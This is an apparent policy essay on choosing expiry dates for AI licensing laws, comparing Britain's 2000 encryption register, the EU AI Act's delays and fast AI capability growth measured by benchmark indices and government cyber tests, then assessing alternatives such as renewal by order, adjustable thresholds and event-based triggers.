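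The second row helps explain why people who agree about the evidence can still disagree about expiry dates. Someone who thinks licensing might prevent a catastrophe will set *B* very high, and should want an expiry date only if a good regime is almost certain to be renewed. Someone who mainly fears that licensing will protect large companies from competition will set *C* higher than *B*, and should be keener on a date.

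The model treats a regime as either good or bad, although Congress could amend a mediocre one. It allows for only one expiry date, and leaves out both the time and effort that the renewal debate takes and the chance that Congress revives a lapsed law. It also assumes that companies behave the same way under temporary and permanent laws, which Gersen doubts, and that a good permanent law is certain to survive, although it could be repealed. Nobody has measured *r*, *s* or *q* for AI licensing.

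The model's biggest omission may be politics. Ranchordás notes that opponents are more willing to accept a law if they know the old legal position will return when it ends. If Congress would never pass a permanent licence, the only alternative to a temporary one is no licence, which scores zero. The temporary law scores 57 in the second row, so a supporter of licensing who could not get the permanent version should still vote for the temporary one.

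## How long the period should be when the technology changes quickly

In a House of Lords committee on 14 March 2000, Baroness Buscombe, for the Conservatives, moved to cut the time ministers had to start the encryption register from five years to three. She argued that technology and markets were moving so fast that any regulations needed a review every year. If ministers could not oversee a sound voluntary arrangement well within three years, she said, they would have failed the industry (Hansard, *Official Report Of The Grand Committee On The Electronic Communications Bill*, 2000).

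Lord Sainsbury, the science minister, replied that five years was "not a figure plucked at random" and explained the timetable behind it. The industry expected tScheme to open in the third quarter of 2000, but if it was delayed, it might not be fully working until almost a year after royal assent. It would then need about another year to settle down, while providers won approval, found customers and dealt with early problems. Ministers could start to assess it only after that, ahead of the review they had promised for 2004.

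He thought a three-year limit would make ministers judge the scheme by its early problems, and that they might then start a statutory scheme nobody needed, or let the power lapse and regret it. Buscombe withdrew her amendment. The committee could not hold votes, so she could have raised it again only at a later stage.

Sainsbury's timetable was about right. tScheme had approved three companies by the end of October 2002, 29 months after royal assent. A three-year power would have lapsed in May 2003, leaving ministers about seven months to draw conclusions from those three companies.

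But Parliament could have addressed Buscombe's worry about speed without the three-year limit, by keeping the five years and requiring a published report every year on how the industry scheme was doing. Earlier that afternoon Sainsbury had refused even a statutory annual report on the official register, because he thought ministers already had enough ways to inform Parliament.

### A rule for choosing the term

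Sainsbury's sum can be turned into a general rule. A temporary power needs time for officials to set it up, for evidence to build up, and for legislators to pass a renewal:

$$T \ge S + E + L$$

Here *T* is the whole term, *S* is the set-up time, *E* is the period over which legislators want evidence, and *L* is the time they need to legislate. In the British case *S* was about two years, if it includes the time for the new arrangements to settle in. A review in 2004 would have left between 5 and 17 months for *L*, depending on when in the year the review began.

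If Congress gave the duties in the FRONTIER Act the three-year term of the June draft, it would have time to see roughly one completed audit of each large developer before starting work on a renewal. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives allows 180 days for the main regulations and gives large developers until the first anniversary of enactment to publish their frameworks and hire someone to audit their compliance. If Congress needs another year to pass a renewal, about one year is left for gathering evidence.

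Congress would know even less about the licensed verification organisations, which are the most novel part of the bill. The largest developers would not have to hire one until a year after the first licence is granted. If officials granted that licence on the day they finished the regulations, this duty would begin 18 months after enactment, and the first report could arrive as late as month 24, when the renewal debate would be starting.

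The year for renewal is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it.

| Time Congress needs to renew | Evidence on frameworks and audits, three-year term | Same, five-year term | Evidence on licensed organisations, three-year term | Same, five-year term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18 months | 42 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 36 months | 6 months | 30 months |
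| 18 months | 6 months | 30 months | None | 24 months |
| 24 months | None | 24 months | None | 18 months |

The table slightly understates how much Congress could review, because members can go on reading audits while they debate. A developer could also comply early, which would give Congress more to look at. But the table also understates the set-up time, because its dates are right only if officials meet every deadline and a suitable organisation applies on the first day.

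The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that is usually wary of regulation, counted the expiry dates among its greatest concerns about the June draft, because the draft would build a large system of governance and then wind most of it down after three years. The draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and a staff of technical experts. Good engineers may not want a government job that could end so soon, and their reluctance would lengthen the set-up time further.

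### Europe's moved dates

Setting up a regulatory regime can take much longer than planned, as the European Union's AI Act shows. It came into force in August 2024 and gave companies two years to prepare for the main duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those that help employers choose staff. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to start. It postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

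The first group of duties will take 40 months to set up instead of 24. If the AI Act had been set to expire after three years, it would have ended in August 2027, before those duties began.

The episode also gives a rough figure for *L*. European legislators took about eight months to pass a fairly narrow amendment under a hard deadline, so a year to renew a contested American law does not look excessive.

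They were postponing the start of some duties, which is easier than saving a law from expiry, because being late meant only some confusion about what companies had to do. But if a legislature often moves its dates, fewer people will plan around them, and that would apply to expiry dates as well. Companies that had spent money to be ready by August 2026 gained little over those that had waited, so more of them may wait next time.

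### How far AI moves in three years

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would rise by about 42 points during a three-year law. That is almost twice the 24-point difference between GPT-4 (released in March 2023, score 126) and GPT-5 (released in August 2025, score 150).

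A three-year law passed in December 2023 would be expiring now. On Epoch's trend lines, the best models were at about 128 when it passed. Congress would have gathered its evidence in the law's second year, when the trend rose from about 141 to 155. By the expiry date it had reached 169. Members would be renewing the law for the models of 2027 to 2029 based on audits from 2025.

However, the trend does not reliably predict progress over the next term. Epoch AI found in an earlier analysis that the index had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A legislator who relied on the old rate in April 2024 would have expected a rise of 24 points over three years, but the newer rate gives 45. Growth in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task that a model can finish, sped up by 40% at about the same time. The index also does not measure danger,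 so a rise of 40 points might bring a model that can run a laboratory or one that is only better at examinations.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute measure something closer to danger. In April 2026 the institute ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

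The institute then built harder networks with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December the AI Security Institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run, including all 12 by GPT-6.2 Astra, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, had failed every time.

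These results come from models with their safeguards switched off, attacking a network that nobody was actively defending, so they do not show what a criminal could do with the public version. The two networks are also different tests, and nobody can say how much harder the second is. Still, the best models went from sometimes beating a weak network to always beating a hardened one in less than eight months, which is shorter than the set-up period of any of the laws discussed here.

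*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute's experts had spent five months building the test, Zero Energy, and expected it to last for some time. Five months is nearly as long as the FRONTIER Act gives officials to write their first regulations. If those regulations named a particular test, the test could be useless by the time they took effect.

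### Encryption services from 2000 to 2005

Encryption also changed in the years before Part I lapsed. In 2001 the US government adopted a new standard cipher, AES, to replace one from the 1970s. In early 2005 researchers announced a weakness in SHA-1, a method widely used in digital signatures. But a company that issued certificates was doing much the same job in 2005 as in 2000. Providers could deal with such changes by switching algorithms or using longer keys, and the Act's definition of their services covered the new methods as well as the old.

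Peers expected faster change than occurred. In the debate of February 2000, Lord Sharman told the House about "dog years", the idea that internet technology develops in a seventh of the usual time (Hansard). By that measure, the five years ministers had to start the register were equivalent to 35 ordinary years. He was supporting voluntary codes, which he thought could keep up better than legislation. His remark may have been true of the internet as a whole, but the market for trust services moved slowly.

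There is no equivalent of Epoch's index for encryption services, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that evidence about those services stayed useful for longer than evidence about AI does. If ministers had asked customers in 2002 whether they trusted tScheme, the answers would still have been useful in 2005. An AI auditor's finding from three years ago would describe a model that hardly anyone still uses.

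### What follows from speed

Buscombe concluded that rules go out of date when technology changes quickly, so their terms should be short. Others conclude that the danger may be growing, so a gap in the law would do more harm each year, and the rules should have long terms or no expiry date.

Buscombe's conclusion depends on what the statute contains. A duty to publish a safety framework and follow it does not become outdated quickly, and the same is true of the FRONTIER Act's standard for auditors, which is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Computing thresholds and named tests become outdated very quickly, but Congress can leave those to a regulator. Her argument also works only if legislators improve the rules at each renewal, and they often do not. British ministers got control orders renewed every year, and Parliament never changed the underlying powers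 at renewal.

A shorter term also does little to keep the evidence current. If a renewal takes a year, the newest evidence Congress has when it starts work will be a year old on the expiry date, whether the law lasts three years or ten. Members who worry about outdated evidence should want a quicker renewal procedure, since a short term without one leaves them with less evidence.

The case for long terms also has weak points. The cyber tests are good evidence that some dangerous abilities are growing, but the institute points out that defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses first. The net danger could therefore rise or fall. A gap in the law leads to deaths only if the lapsed law was preventing harm, and a few years without incident will not show whether it was.

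More frequent expiry dates create more chances of a gap. Suppose each renewal has a 90% chance of passing on time. Over 15 years, a law with a three-year term needs four renewals, at years 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the chance that at least one fails is 34%. A law with a five-year term needs two, and the chance is 19%. If the danger is growing, later failures would be the most harmful, and legislators may well be paying less attention after several uneventful renewals.

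Fast progress also makes bad rules more harmful, which supporters of permanent licensing tend to leave out. If a clumsy licence delays a useful model by a year, patients and businesses lose a year's progress, which is a bigger loss in a field gaining 14 index points a year than in a slow one. Because speed makes both kinds of mistake more harmful, it is a strong reason to make the details of a law easy to change, but on its own it is a poor guide to how long the law should last.

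A fixed term of five years therefore looks better than three for an AI licensing law that Congress must renew by statute. Someone who thinks licensing is probably harmful could reasonably prefer three, since they would accept a lapse even without much evidence. Both sides might do better with something other than a fixed date.

### Alternatives to a fixed date

**Renewal by order** shortens *L*. British ministers took about five weeks in 2021 to extend their powers over terrorism suspects. If an American renewal took two months instead of twelve, a three-year law with one year of set-up would produce 22 months of evidence instead of 12. But legislators can only accept or reject the existing text, which is a serious drawback when that text is out of date. An order would work best for a single short extension, to let a late set of audits arrive before Congress writes a new Act.

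**Short licences under a permanent power** leave the frequent decisions to the regulator. It can change the conditions at each renewal, and if it does nothing the developer has to stop, so there is no gap in protection. Even a one-year licence is long in this industry. In the 21 months from September 2024, Epoch's list of record-holders grew to 13 models, one about every eight weeks. For most of its term, a licence for a single model would cover a product that several others had overtaken, so the regulator would probably have to license the developer and attach conditions to each new release. Companies would depend heavily on officials answering on time, and legislators would never have to reconsider the power itself.

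**Adjustable thresholds** deal with the part of a law that goes out of date fastest. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to set the computing threshold to cover the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. Greater efficiency normally calls for a lower threshold, but the Under Secretary may only raise it. Reviews are compulsory every two years, which is 28 index points on the current trend, and a change takes effect at least 180 days after publication.

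The one-way rule is defensible because raising the threshold frees companies from the law, while lowering it would bring in developers that Congress never voted to regulate, perhaps including universities and small firms. Congress could meet this concern by letting the Under Secretary lower the threshold for one year at a time. The law would then cover smaller developers when the evidence supported it, and their coverage would end after a year unless officials renewed their finding.

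**Tying the date to an event** avoids guessing how long set-up will take. The Commission first suggested this for the delayed European duties, which would have started once it had confirmed that the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest start dates. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which are easier for companies to plan around. An American licensing law could expire three years after the first licensed organisation delivered a report, or seven years after enactment if that came sooner. Without the seven-year limit, officials could keep the law in force indefinitely by never licensing anyone. If the first report came within four years of enactment, Congress would have two years of evidence and a year to legislate.

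A capability makes a worse trigger for expiry. A licensing law set to end when a model first broke into Zero Energy would have ended just as the danger it addressed became more credible. Developers would also have a reason to train or prompt a model to do well or badly on the test, depending on whether they wanted the law to end or continue. Capabilities are more useful for starting a review. The FRONTIER Act already has a version of this, although it concerns individual companies. If a verification organisation concludes that a model's newly discovered abilities undermine the organisation's earlier report, it has seven days to say so, and the developer has seven more to respond. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time. Congress could add a duty to hold a hearing within, say, 60 days of a public test result showing such abilities.

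**A fallback rule**, such as the six-month wind-down suggested for accidental lapses, settles what happens if the legislature is late. The length of the wind-down matters less than which side is comfortable with the fallback. Supporters can relax if the whole law continues, as departments in Canada have done with their yearly deferrals, and opponents can relax if everything stops.

A better fallback would give both developers and safety advocates a reason to want a proper renewal. Existing safety conditions, incident reporting and emergency orders could continue for a year, so that the public did not suddenly lose their protection. During that year the regulator could not write new rules, and states could again enforce their own. Developers would dislike obeying both sets of rules, and safety advocates would dislike federal rules that nobody could update while the models kept improving.
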